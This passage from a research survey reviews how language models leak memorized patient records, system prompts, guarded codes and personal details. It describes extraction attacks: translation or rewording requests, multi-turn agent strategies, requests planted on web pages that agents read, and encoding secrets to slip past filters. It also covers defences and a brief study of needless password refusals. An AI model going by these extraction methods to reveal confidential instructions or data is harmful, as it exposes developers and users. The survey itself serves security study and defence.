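The appointment details were the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the provider's name and the location of the practice. A family member could find all of these in an appointment reminder. They include no medical information, yet prompts containing them retrieved far more information than prompts containing a name and a list of medications. They also resemble the opening of the notes in the training data, which fits the *Hubble* finding that models recall facts best when the prompt matches the original text.

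#### Differences between conditions

With the appointment details, the score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For patients outside the training data, the scores were 0.29 and 0.32 lower, or about 0.62 and 0.50. Most of the model's success with these two conditions therefore appears to have come from memory.

The scores were lower for bipolar disorder (0.78), PTSD (0.68), anxiety (0.67) and depression (0.58), and the result for depression was not clearly better than chance. Anxiety and depression were also by far the most common conditions in the training data, affecting 66% and 48% of patients, compared with 8% for abortion and 1% for HIV. A model trained on records where depression is this common may also mention it in notes about patients who do not have it, which would make true and false mentions hard to tell apart. Highly plausible secrets would then be harder to learn from the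 model's output. However, six conditions are too few to establish this pattern.

The scores cover only notes that mentioned the condition, including those that denied it. For patients in the training data, 76 of 200 notes mentioned abortion and 62 of 200 mentioned HIV. Notes that attributed an abortion to the patient were right 98% of the time. The baseline for comparison is 84%, the share of patients with notes mentioning abortion who had had one. For HIV, the corresponding figures were 100% and 79%.

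The matching was also weaker for HIV than for most other conditions. The ratio of men to women differed noticeably between HIV patients inside and outside the training data. This could have affected the comparison, although the prompt with appointment details did not state the patient's sex.

#### Copied text that reveals little

The researchers also searched the model's notes for runs of at least 30 tokens that matched a patient's real records. When the model was given the appointment details, 95.9% of its notes contained at least one such run. These notes drew on an average of 2.81 different records, so details of one visit could lead the model to reveal information from others.

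Much of this text revealed little about the patient. About 36% of the matching tokens came from templates, such as standard lists of symptoms a patient did not have, and 45% of the matching passages also appeared in other patients' records. Counting every match as a privacy breach would have exaggerated the harm.

Repetition within a patient's own records is more worrying. Doctors often copy text from earlier notes into new ones, so a model may see the same medical history many times. Of the memorized passages that were both medically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that this copying probably makes sensitive details easier to memorize, although they did not test this by varying the number of copies.

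Ronaghi and colleagues' results come from one model, trained three times on identifiable notes about patients chosen for their sensitive histories. Removing names before training might reduce the risk, as might further training to follow instructions and refuse requests. The researchers tested neither, and warn that instruction training could also make a model more responsive to requests for patients' information.

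## System prompts

Most of the secrets described so far were stored in a model's weights. A system prompt is a context secret, text that an application's developer places before the user's messages. It may set out the assistant's role, the tools it can use, the format of its answers and the requests it should refuse. The model certainly has this text in its input, so a leak depends on whether a request retrieves it and whether the model refuses.

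A system prompt is harder to protect than a password. It can run to thousands of tokens of ordinary language, so a fragment or a paraphrase can still be useful to a competitor or an attacker, whereas a password is short and a thief needs every character. The model also has to use its system prompt constantly, but it can avoid mentioning a password or a short code.

### What counts as recovering a prompt

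Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, gave the first systematic account of which prompts leak. They define four kinds of recovery:

- Exact: the reply contains the whole prompt, word for word.
- Fragment: the reply contains a run of consecutive tokens from the prompt, such as 12 in a row.
- Approximate: the similarity between the recovered text and the prompt reaches a chosen threshold.
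- Functional: a model does a task about as well with the recovered text as with the original prompt.

For approximate recovery, the similarity is

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the shorter text),

where d is the number of token insertions and deletions needed to make the matching parts identical. If a 100-token prompt comes back with five tokens replaced, d is 10, because each replacement counts as a deletion and an insertion. The similarity is then 0.9.

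Liang and colleagues count a prompt as functionally recovered if its average score on a set of test questions is close to the original's. They applied this test to recovered prompts whose similarity to the originals was below 0.9. GPT-3.5's scores fell by only five points on one language task and one point on another, and on some other measures the recovered prompts worked better than the originals. A test for exact recovery would have counted all of these prompts as safe.

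### Length, familiarity and copying

Liang and colleagues collected 961 prompts: 243 instructions for standard language tasks, 233 leaked prompts from customized versions of ChatGPT, 332 descriptions of functions that a model can call, and 153 role-play prompts. They tried to extract these with direct requests and with requests that disguised their purpose. The share of prompts recovered from Llama-2-7B with a similarity of 1 was 2% for direct requests and 37% for disguised ones. The model could evidently copy many prompts that it did not reveal when asked directly.

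Longer prompts were harder to recover in full, but Llama-2-7B was more likely to reveal a fragment of them. For prompts averaging 663 tokens, it revealed 12 consecutive tokens almost every time. As with API keys, a longer text gives a model more chances to make an error, and a single error makes the copy incomplete. But even with a few errors, a copy of a long prompt still contains many correct sequences of 12 tokens.

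#### Perplexity

Prompts with lower perplexity tended to leak more, as the plausibility explanation predicts. Liang and colleagues suggest that models more readily reproduce familiar text. The pattern was weaker for Phi-1.5B, a small model that leaked little of most prompts, even those with low perplexity.

This correlation could come from other differences between the prompts, so the attempts to change perplexity are more informative. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

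| Version of the prompts | Average perplexity | Recovered with a similarity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.67 | 37% |
| Reworded to lower perplexity | 23.95 | 67% |
| Reworded to raise perplexity | 52.04 | 59% |
| Unfamiliar tokens inserted at random | 78.10 | 14% |

Rewording the prompts to make them less familiar made them leak more. Liang and colleagues suggest this happened because a language model wrote the new versions, which would make them familiar to language models. But they measured familiarity by perplexity, and the new versions had higher perplexity, which should mean they were less familiar. Either perplexity doesn't capture the kind of familiarity that matters, or rewording changed something else that makes a prompt easy to repeat.

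#### Attention heads that copy

Liang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism behind the leaks. When a language model chooses its next token, components called attention heads give different weights to the earlier tokens. For each head, the researchers measured how strongly it linked each token of the prompt to the same token in the reply. If these weights are a₁ to a_N for a prompt of N tokens, the head's score is their geometric mean,

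(a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N)^(1/N).

Liang and colleagues compared three prompts that the model had reproduced exactly with three that it had not reproduced at all. In the successful cases, eight to ten attention heads had unusually high scores, and these heads tended to be the same across prompts. They appeared to copy the prompt one token at a time. The researchers suggest that models may learn this ability in pretraining and that certain requests activate it.

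Six cases are too few to establish how common this is. The finding also describes how a model copies a prompt once it has started, but something else may determine whether it starts. Liang and colleagues propose disabling the heads, which would be a direct test, but they did not try it.

### Why function descriptions leaked word for word

The function descriptions were in JSON, a data format that uses labels, brackets and quotation marks. They contained web addresses and generated keys, which are hard to predict, so Liang and colleagues expected them to be harder to recover than natural-language instructions of similar length. Recovery of short fragments did not clearly differ between the two. As prompts got longer, full recovery of the natural-language instructions fell almost to zero, but the models could still reproduce some of the function descriptions in full.

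This result partly supports the plausibility explanation. Much of a function description is standard, with the same labels in the same order, so most of it may be easy for a model to predict. The descriptions were also public, and some of them may have been in the models' training data.

However, copying explains better than plausibility how the models reproduced the web addresses and keys. A model that only followed the usual format would get these parts wrong, and the models that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested could copy random codes from their input.

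Structure may explain the rest. A model can reword a sentence and keep its meaning, but changing a label or an address in a function description would break the description. Models may therefore repeat JSON exactly and paraphrase ordinary instructions, which would produce a gap in full recovery even if both types leaked equally often. The researchers also introduced each function description with an extra sentence and put it in quotation marks, which could have made it easier to pick out and copy. Testing the same content in JSON and in prose, with the same introduction, would help separate these explanations.

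These experiments used models that are now old, including Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4. The longest prompts in the length comparisons had about 1,000 tokens.

### Tests on commercial models in 2026

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tries to extract system prompts. The agent chooses from 28 strategies, learns which ones work on each model, and can spread an attempt over several messages. The paper reports success on all 41 commercial models tested in January 2026. For 33 of them, a single question about the model's instructions was enough.

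#### How the researchers judged success

For most of these models, the researchers had no copy of the true prompt, so they checked whether repeated attempts and different strategies produced similar descriptions. They converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted an extraction as successful if the average similarity was at least 0.7.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between answers does not show that they are accurate. Only Grok gave the actual wording of its prompt. The researchers rated 29% of the results as detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% as basic descriptions of the model's identity and general guidelines. A model could learn such a description in training and repeat it consistently without having a system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of these never named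 the right one in repeated attempts. The 100% success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much hidden text the models revealed.

Comparisons of extracted prompts with known ones provide better evidence, and they show that some production systems reveal their prompts in detail. The similarity was 0.89 for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose developer had published its prompt, and 0.94 for one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It was 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI, two other programming agents with publicly available prompts. Claude Code's main agent disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions when asked directly.

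#### Which parts came out

Zheng and colleagues list the parts they recovered from ten representative models. All ten descriptions included the model's identity, its general principles and its constraints. Five included rules about which instructions take priority, and four included wording for refusals. The parts that appeared most often were also the easiest for a model to make up, since almost any assistant can generate text about being helpful and avoiding harm.

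The details recovered from Claude Code were more specific, including a ban on changing files for one component and safety rules for Git, a system for managing versions of code. Such details are better evidence of a leak because a model is unlikely to invent the same ones.

### Longer prompts and agents

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot based on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts had about 100 tokens and described only a role. The most complex came from real products, and some had about 4,000 tokens of tools, procedures and safety rules. A simple extraction method did steadily worse as complexity increased. Length, structure and built-in defences all increased between the lowest and highest levels, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

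#### Measuring the important details

Li and colleagues argue that common measures of word overlap can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. In their example, the true prompt told an agent to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. A text telling the agent to refuse both tasks scored 84 out of 100, while a correct summary of the prompt in a different format scored 27. They therefore also measured the share of a prompt's key terms that an attacker recovered, such as the names of tools, specialist concepts and rules.

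Their own method, ExtraHerO, reconstructs a prompt section by section and uses the gaps to choose its next request. It recovered 30.9% of key terms from the chatbot on average, compared with 16.5% for simple requests. Results varied widely between prompts. ExtraHerO recovered every key term from one warehouse assistant's prompt, including the names of three functions and the rule for checking demand when stock fell below ten units. The recovered text also listed duties not in the original, such as regulatory compliance. The measure does not penalize such additions, so a recovered prompt with a perfect score can still contain errors.

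#### Agents that show only their actions

Li and colleagues then tested six agents that operate phones, web browsers or computers. Users usually see only the actions of such agents, so the researchers put their requests on web pages that the agents read, and the agents could leak information through the text they typed. Simple requests recovered no key terms from any of the six. The table shows the results for ExtraHerO, with similarity of meaning scored out of 100.

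| Agent | Device | Key terms recovered | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 76.9% | 82.5 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 33.3% | 82.5 |
| BrowserUse | Web browser | 26.7% | 86.2 |
| SeeAct | Web browser | 4.0% | 78.0 |
| Agent-S | Computer | 34.6% | 86.8 |
| UFO | Computer | 17.1% | 79.3 |

The similarity scores are close together, but the share of key terms recovered ranges from 4% to 77%. Li and colleagues attribute SeeAct's low figure to its very long tool descriptions, which the recovered text condensed. An older extraction method scored 74 for similarity on MobileAgent without recovering any key terms. A text can therefore resemble a system prompt in meaning but reveal none of its important details. *Just Ask* used a different embedding model, so its scores are not directly comparable, but they could have the same weakness.

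Recovered prompts can also help with later attacks. Li and colleagues tried to make the chatbot follow an attacker's instruction instead of its developer's. This worked 13% of the time without a recovered prompt and 77% of the time with one from ExtraHerO. But prompts from a method that recovered only 0.3% of key terms also raised the success rate, to 41%. The researchers worded the attack differently when they included a recovered prompt, so the wording may account for part of the increase.

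### Telling a model not to reveal its prompt

A common defence is to instruct the model not to disclose its system prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models with known prompts and found that it reduced average similarity by only 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676. For Claude Opus 4.5, similarity rose slightly. A longer defence that described the known types of attack and how to respond to them reduced the average by 18.4%.

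Li and colleagues tested a similar instruction, and the size of its effect depended on the measure. The share of key terms that ExtraHerO recovered from the chatbot fell from 49.9% to 14.6%, a much larger drop than in *Just Ask*. (The 49.9% is higher than in their main test, probably because they used different prompts.) But similarity fell only from 81.4 to 72.6, or about 11%, which is much closer to that paper's result.

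The two studies may therefore disagree largely because they measured different things. A model that refuses to quote its instructions will still explain what it does, which may be enough for a high similarity score. For example, anyone who uses a warehouse assistant can tell that it manages stock. The names of its functions and the stock level at which it reorders are harder to work out, and an instruction to keep the prompt private may protect these details better than it protects the assistant's general purpose.

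The attackers also differed. Li and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure once the chatbot recognized and refused it, and they had not designed their method to get around defences. The agent in *Just Ask* could change strategy after a refusal. The larger reduction may therefore not hold against a persistent attacker. It also comes from GPT-4o, which is much older than the models in the other test.

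### Protective text and filters

Some defences change the prompt itself, for example by replacing it with an optimized substitute or encoding it in the model's internal calculations (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*). Many of these methods need access to the model's internals, which developers using a commercial service do not have.

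Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, propose a method that works without this access. It leaves the original wording alone and adds a protective passage, called a shield, at the end. Another language model writes five candidate shields at a time, sees how the best ones so far have performed, and tries to improve on them over ten rounds. Each candidate receives the score

L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U),

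where lower is better. L measures how much of the prompt leaks in the most successful of 50 extraction attempts. U compares the quality of the model's ordinary answers with and without the shield, so 1 means no change. A shield with L = 0.3 and U = 0.85 scores 5.3, while one with L = 0.6 and U = 0.9 scores 0.6. The method therefore rejects shields that prevent leaks by making the assistant noticeably less useful.

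The table shows results for 30 synthetic system prompts and a set of 59 extraction requests that Jawad and Brunel had not used to create the shields. A language model judged whether each reply contained a full paraphrase of the prompt. The filter blocked any reply that repeated five consecutive words from the prompt.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
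| Instruction not to disclose | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Five-word filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Optimized shield | 8% | 5% | 4% |

The filter depended on exact wording, so when the researchers asked for the prompt in another language, leakage with the filter rose to 32%, 48% and 11%, close to the rates with no defence. With the shield, leakage was 9%, 6% and 3%. The models' ordinary answers were about as good as before.

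The measured leak rate again depended heavily on the choice of measure. With polite requests and no defence, GPT-5-mini never reproduced any of the 30 prompts almost word for word, but it gave a full paraphrase 54% of the time. A test for copied text alone would have found no leaks. The judge counted only paraphrases that preserved the whole meaning, so a reply that revealed half of a prompt could count as safe.

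These rates are also averages over many requests, and an attacker needs only one request to succeed. Jawad and Brunel did not test conversations in which an attacker builds on earlier replies, the method *Just Ask* used to extract prompts from the most resistant models.

To counter such conversations, Nayan and colleagues' system, AdvGuard, looks for suspicious patterns across a user's messages. Against two automated attacks, it kept exact recovery to at most 1% and recovery of matching passages to at most 9%. In tests with mixed traffic, it wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless messages. It would not detect an attacker who spread the requests over several accounts. The leakage figures count copied text, so they may leave out paraphrases.

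### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends keeping passwords and keys in systems that the model can't read directly, and enforcing permissions with ordinary software. For example, if a bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit in its prompt, the bank's own systems should enforce the limit so that even customers who know the limit can't exceed it.

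The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks renamed this entry "hidden context exposure", as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, and widened it to cover other text that users are not meant to see, such as tool descriptions and policy information. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that developers should assume attackers can discover all of this text.

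This advice is sound for passwords and permissions, since none of the defences above stopped every leak. It is less useful to a company whose product depends on carefully written instructions. The company can move a database password out of the prompt, but the model must read the instructions to follow them. Their commercial value is also the hardest part to protect, because a competitor may need only a text that produces similar behaviour. OWASP warns that users can work out many of an application's rules by watching how it responds, and even unrelated text from a model can carry traces of its hidden instructions.

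## Passwords and codes that a model is told to guard

Secrecy is easier to test with a short code than with a whole system prompt. Researchers put the code in the system prompt, tell the model never to reveal it, and see whether anyone can extract it. If the code is random, a program can check each reply for it, so nobody has to judge how much a vague answer gave away.

Some developers leave credentials in system prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found access secrets in 1.6% of the prompts that leaked from commercial applications. One travel planner's prompt contained its API key for a mapping service. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included instructions meant to prevent leaks.

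### The Nevan audit

Earlier tests of this kind covered between two and ten models. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini tested far more in an audit called Nevan, described in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). They used the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. On 6 October 2026, the catalogue listed 363 suitable models, not counting duplicates.

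Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and an order to protect it in any form, including translations, poems and games. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then chatted with each model to try to extract the code, and changed its approach after refusals. The software hid the code from the agent, so the agent could not carry it from one conversation to another. An attempt succeeded only if a reply contained all 16 characters in order.

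The agent extracted the code from 296 models, 82% of the catalogue, and failed to extract it from 50. The researchers could not test the other 17, some of which produced only audio or were no longer available.

Most of the models that leaked the code did so early, with 234 giving it up to methods the researchers had specified in advance, mainly requests to translate or reword the instructions. Methods from the research literature worked on two more. The agent got the code from another 59 while working alone for about five and a half hours, and from one more with human steering. It also extracted the code from four models released after the catalogue was fixed. In at least 272 of these 300 cases, the successful conversation contained a single message from the agent.

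The 50 models that resisted include recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 also resisted, but the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 leaked. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not design the audit to compare developers or model families, and a single success can depend on luck.

### Models that failed at least once

The audit's 82% is the share of models that leaked their code at least once, not the chance that a request will cause a leak. A model that reveals its code every time counts the same as one that reveals it once in a hundred conversations. The agent also stopped testing a model after its first leak, so some models faced one attempt and others faced dozens. This means the results don't show which methods work best, since methods tried earlier had more chances to succeed. French featured in 119 of the successes, but that doesn't show it works better than other methods,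 because the agent tried it first.

The result for the 50 resistant models is also uncertain. In the last stage, the agent and the researcher held about 2,700 conversations, mostly with models that had not yet leaked, and extracted one more code. But a model that leaked in 5.8% of conversations would still have a 5% chance of getting through 50 independent conversations without leaking.

Other studies measure the share of prompts that a model handles correctly. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tested GPT-5 Mini on fixed sets of prompts from two public games. The model behaved correctly on 99% of prompts from Gandalf, in which players try to make a model reveal a password, and on 86% of prompts from Tensor Trust, in which players write defences and attack each other's. GPT-5 Mini was also one of the 50 models that resisted in the Nevan audit, so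 a model that fails on some prompts can still pass a test that measures only whether it ever leaked.

#### What counts as a leak

Exact matching suits a long random code but is less reliable for ordinary words, which a model may write by accident. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) used passwords such as IMPECCABLE, and models sometimes produced them in reply to harmless, unrelated requests. Some of these replies clearly presented the word as the password, while others just used it in a sentence, where a reader wouldn't notice it. The researchers told these apart by checking whether the word was in capitals, and in most of their analysis they counted only the first kind.

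Exact matching also misses partial and encoded leaks. MiMo-v2.6-Pro counted as resistant in the Nevan audit although it had leaked part of the code. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also noticed behaviour in this model that might let an attacker work out the code indirectly. *IHEval* (2025) uses a broader rule in its password test, where a model also fails if it repeats more than half of the words in its system message.

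Exact matching also cannot detect the kind of indirect leak that Fairoze and colleagues found in harmless replies. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) recovered 24 of 50 four-digit codes from lists of random numbers, after discarding every list that contained the code or a close variant. They needed access to the model's weights, which ordinary users of a commercial service do not have.

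### The 2024 SaTML competition

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier contest at a conference on secure machine learning. An attack succeeded whenever the attacker learned the secret, whatever form the model had given it in. Each secret was a random string of six letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B. Teams defended it with extra instructions and could add two filters, one written as a short program and one run by a language model. Other teams then tried to extract the secret, with ten guesses for each defence.

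The organizers accepted 44 defences, after excluding those that made the model much less useful for ordinary tasks. Attackers broke all 44 at least once, but only 5,461 of their 137,063 conversations succeeded. The failure rate was therefore 100% when counted by defence and 4% when counted by conversation. The headline figure from the Nevan audit is closer in kind to the rate by defence.

Attackers succeeded more often in longer conversations. The published breakdown implies a success rate of about 3% for conversations with one message from the attacker and about 10% for those with four or more. Persistence may have helped, but the teams that held long conversations may also have been more skilled.

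#### Encoded and partial disclosure

The winning defences used filters that removed the secret and its obvious variants from replies. Attackers got around these filters by having the model give the secret's characters separately or in another form. A test that looked only for the original string would have missed these leaks.

Some defences also changed the capitalization of every reply. An attacker who knows the letters of a six-letter secret but not their capitalization still has 2⁶, or 64, possibilities to try, so ten guesses would find the right one about 16% of the time. The winning attackers got the model to describe the capitalization separately, so they did not have to guess.

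A filter could even give information away. Some filters replaced the secret's characters wherever they appeared, which distorted ordinary answers and showed attackers which characters the secret contained. There are about 57 billion possible strings of six letters and digits, but only 720 if the attacker knows the six characters and they are all different. Other defences responded differently when the exact secret appeared in a reply, so attackers could confirm a guess without using one of their ten attempts.

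Winning teams also put false secrets in the prompt as decoys. These misled some attackers, but others collected the decoys and told the model to ignore them.

GPT-3.5, the more capable model, was not clearly easier to defend than Llama-2. It was better at following protective instructions, but six of the seven best defences used Llama-2. One winning team suggests that GPT-3.5 was harder to get to comply with an attack but, when it did comply, was better at encoding the secret in ways that got past the filters.

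The two tests can't show whether models have become better at guarding codes. The competition used shorter secrets, human attackers and purpose-built defences, while the Nevan audit gave every model the same instructions and no filter.

### The same code under different labels

The code in the Nevan audit had no stated purpose. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that the same 16 characters would matter far more if the prompt called them an API key, patient data or the password to a customer database. They did not test whether models would protect the string better under these labels, but proposed doing so as a follow-up.

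Such a test would separate a secret's structure from its meaning. The string would have the same length, randomness and tokens under every label, so any difference in leakage would have to come from the label. This comparison isn't possible with naturally occurring secrets. The card numbers and email addresses in Maldonado Romero's tests, for example, differed in both format and meaning.

#### Why a label might matter

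Developers have named specific kinds of secret for models to protect. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which trained models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, compared its method with a system message that told the model not to reveal passwords, API keys or other private information. A model that has often seen such instructions might refuse more readily when a prompt contains one of these terms.

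Guo and colleagues warn that training can teach a model the shortcut of refusing whenever it sees a password. Their training data therefore include prompts that give a password and state that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to share it. GPT-5 Mini scored 79% on tasks designed to detect needless refusals before training and 100% after. These tasks cover many rules besides secrecy, so the 79% does not show how often the model refused to share passwords. But a model that has learned this shortcut could be more likely to leak a code if the prompt calls it something less familiar than a password.

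A label could also make a secret easier to extract by making it stand out. Fairoze and colleagues varied how a prompt presented a two-digit number, then tried to infer the number from the model's ordinary output. With Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered it 38% of the time when the prompt called it a secret code and contained few other numbers, but 3% of the time when it was one line in a memory file with many other numbers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 54% and 60%. The secret was a two-digit number in both prompts, so its presentation mattered for Claude. The experiment did not compare different kinds of secret, and it measured inference, not direct disclosure.

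#### The closest experiments

In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, Mahapatra (2026) came closer to the proposed test by changing only the label on a record. An AI agent read a fictional customer's record and chose whether to send a message to an outside agent. Its instructions prohibited sending confidential or sensitive information without permission. Each of ten records appeared with a confidential label, with no label, and with a label saying it was public and could be shared.

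The table shows how many of 40 trials leaked at least one of six values word for word.

| Model | Confidential label | No label | Public label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

Three of the four models leaked more when the record was labeled public. The effect of the confidential label is unclear because the models leaked so little without a label that it could hardly have reduced leaks further. The labels also changed whether the agent had permission to share the record, whereas a model told that a code is an API key is still told to protect it.

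The kind of secret may also matter. Each record included a login credential, but only one of the 480 messages or decisions contained it, and that one came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 37 trials where Claude Sonnet 5 leaked a record labelled public, it sent an average of 3.3 of the other five values but never the credential. The agent may have treated credentials as especially sensitive, but credentials also looked different from names and account numbers and may have been less useful in the message.

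OpenAI (2025) ran two tests, Password Protection and Phrase Protection, that hid different strings in system prompts. OpenAI o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored 100% on Password Protection, and Phrase Protection was harder. The style and complexity of the attacks also differed between the tests, so the results can't show whether the type of secret mattered.

In one of these tests, the system prompt told Claude Opus 4 to compare each message with a password. The model recognized in its reasoning that a request was an attempt to extract the password, but its reply explained the comparison and quoted the password in full. A model that has to use a secret has more opportunities to reveal it than one that only has to store it, so an experiment would also need to control for this difference.

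#### How to test the effect of a label

A direct experiment would present each of many random codes without a label and under several labels, such as API key, database password, patient number and discount code. The labels should suit the string, since a model might not believe that 16 random characters are a set of patient records. The instruction to protect the code, the code's position in the prompt and the extraction requests would stay the same. The requests would not mention the labels, and the model would have no task that required the code.

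Each code and label would need to be tested in a fixed number of separate conversations, so that the result is a leakage rate rather than a list of models that failed once. Mahapatra's results show why the unlabelled code must leak fairly often, since otherwise a protective label has no leakage to reduce. Even then, detecting a small difference, such as 10% versus 5%, takes about 430 independent conversations per label at the usual 5% significance and 80% power.

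Researchers could score complete, partial and encoded leaks separately. A refusal that mentions "the API key" reveals the label but none of the code. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents, handles a similar problem by removing words such as "confidential" from a reply before checking what remains. Researchers could also test prompts that allow the model to share the code. If it then refused only when the code was called a password, the label would be causing the refusals.

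The experiment could then keep the labels and change the strings, for instance by replacing the random codes with ordinary words. Suppose random codes leak in 40% of conversations without a label and in 10% when labeled as API keys. If ordinary words show the same drop, the label reduces leaks regardless of what the string looks like. If ordinary words still leak in 40% of conversations when labeled as API keys, the label reduces leaks only when the string also looks like a key.

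## Phone numbers, card numbers and other details given in conversation

People give assistants personal details, such as a phone number for a booking form or a card number for a disputed payment, and these stay in the model's context. The model usually has no instruction to keep them private, so whether it repeats them later depends mostly on what it learned in training about such details.

### The PrivDrift conversations

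Maldonado Romero tested this with 1,000 conversations. Software generated 900 of them and people wrote the other 100. In the first message of each, an invented user made a plausible request that included one secret: a phone number, an email address, a US social security number or a credit card number. About a fifth then went straight to the test question. The rest first had two to six turns of detailed questions and writing tasks on unrelated subjects.

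Each conversation had three alternative endings: a plain question about the secret, a question that gave a reason (such as filling in a form), and an urgent demand. Three models each gave 3,000 replies. The table shows the share of replies that leaked the secret.

| Type of secret | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 78.24% | 57.11% | 81.13% |
| Phone number | 70.89% | 46.13% | 57.24% |
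| Social security number | 0.14% | 1.11% | 5.97% |
| Credit card number | 0.00% | 0.39% | 4.01% |

Difficulty in copying can't explain these gaps. A US phone number has ten digits and a social security number has nine, yet GPT-OSS-120B gave the phone number in 71% of replies and the social security number in almost none. The models also didn't have to recall anything from training data, unlike when they reveal memorized email addresses and phone numbers. However, the plain question named the kind of secret requested, so a model may have reacted to the words "social security number" rather than to the digits.

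#### Measuring the effect of type

Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated, here the type of secret and whether the reply leaked it. It runs from 0, when every type leaks at the same rate, to 1, when the type completely determines the outcome. The formula is

V = √(χ² / (N × m)),

where N is the number of replies and m is one less than the number of rows or columns in the table of results, whichever is smaller. The statistic χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if every type leaked at the same rate. A reply either leaks or doesn't, so m is 1 here. If each type also has the same number of replies, the formula simplifies to

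V² = average of (type's rate − overall rate)² / (overall rate × (1 − overall rate)).

For GPT-OSS-120B, the four rates are 0.7824, 0.7089, 0.0014 and 0, and their average is 0.3732. The squared differences from that average are 0.1675, 0.1127, 0.1382 and 0.1393, and their average is 0.1394. Dividing 0.1394 by 0.3732 × 0.6268, or 0.2339, gives 0.596, and the square root is about 0.77. Maldonado Romero reports 0.7731, slightly more because the groups were not exactly equal in size, and also reports 0.5871 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.6927 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

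For GPT-OSS-120B, the type of secret accounts for about 60% of the variation between replies, a share found by squaring V. Almost all of that share depends on whether the secret is an email address or phone number rather than one of the other two types, since V is still 0.77 when the types are merged into those two groups. V can't be used to tell which property of the groups is responsible.

#### Changing the subject and applying pressure

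The number of turns between the secret and the question had little effect on leakage. Its V was 0.07 for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-VL-235B and 0.11 for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the number of turns explained less than half a percent of the variation. Leakage dipped at about three turns and then rose again.

Maldonado Romero also defines a "privacy half-life", the smallest number of turns after which leakage stays at or below a tenth of its starting rate. No model reached that point within six turns, but the conversations were short. Those with six intervening turns averaged about 760 tokens, and the longest conversation had about 1,060, a tiny fraction of what current models can read. The result shows that a brief change of subject offers little protection, but not what happens after a day's work with the same assistant.

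The wording of the question (V of about 0.07 for each model) also mattered much less than the type of secret. The table shows the share of replies that leaked the secret.

| Question | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39.3% | 28.1% | 38.7% |
| With a reason | 40.5% | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| Urgent | 32.9% | 29.2% | 40.6% |

Urgent requests made GPT-OSS-120B more cautious. They did not have this effect on the other two models, which leaked least when the question came with a reason. A user under pressure may write much like an impostor, and the models seem to have learned different responses to an urgent tone.

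### The same details in pictures

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualLeakBench*, made 500 pictures of sticky notes, each with an invented detail of one of eight types, and gave them to four commercial models. They told the models that the note was the user's own and asked them to read it. They counted a reply as a leak only if it contained the complete detail.

| Type of detail | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3 Flash | Grok-4 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
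|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100.0% | 78.9% | 50.7% | 94.4% |
| Email address | 87.8% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| Phone number | 85.7% | 73.0% | 23.8% | 87.3% |
| PIN | 29.8% | 63.2% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Password | 5.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| API key | 0.0% | 55.6% | 0.0% | 54.0% |
| Social security number | 1.4% | 37.0% | 9.6% | 89.0% |
| Credit card number | 2.0% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 34.7% |
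| All types | 38.2% | 60.6% | 20.4% | 74.4% |

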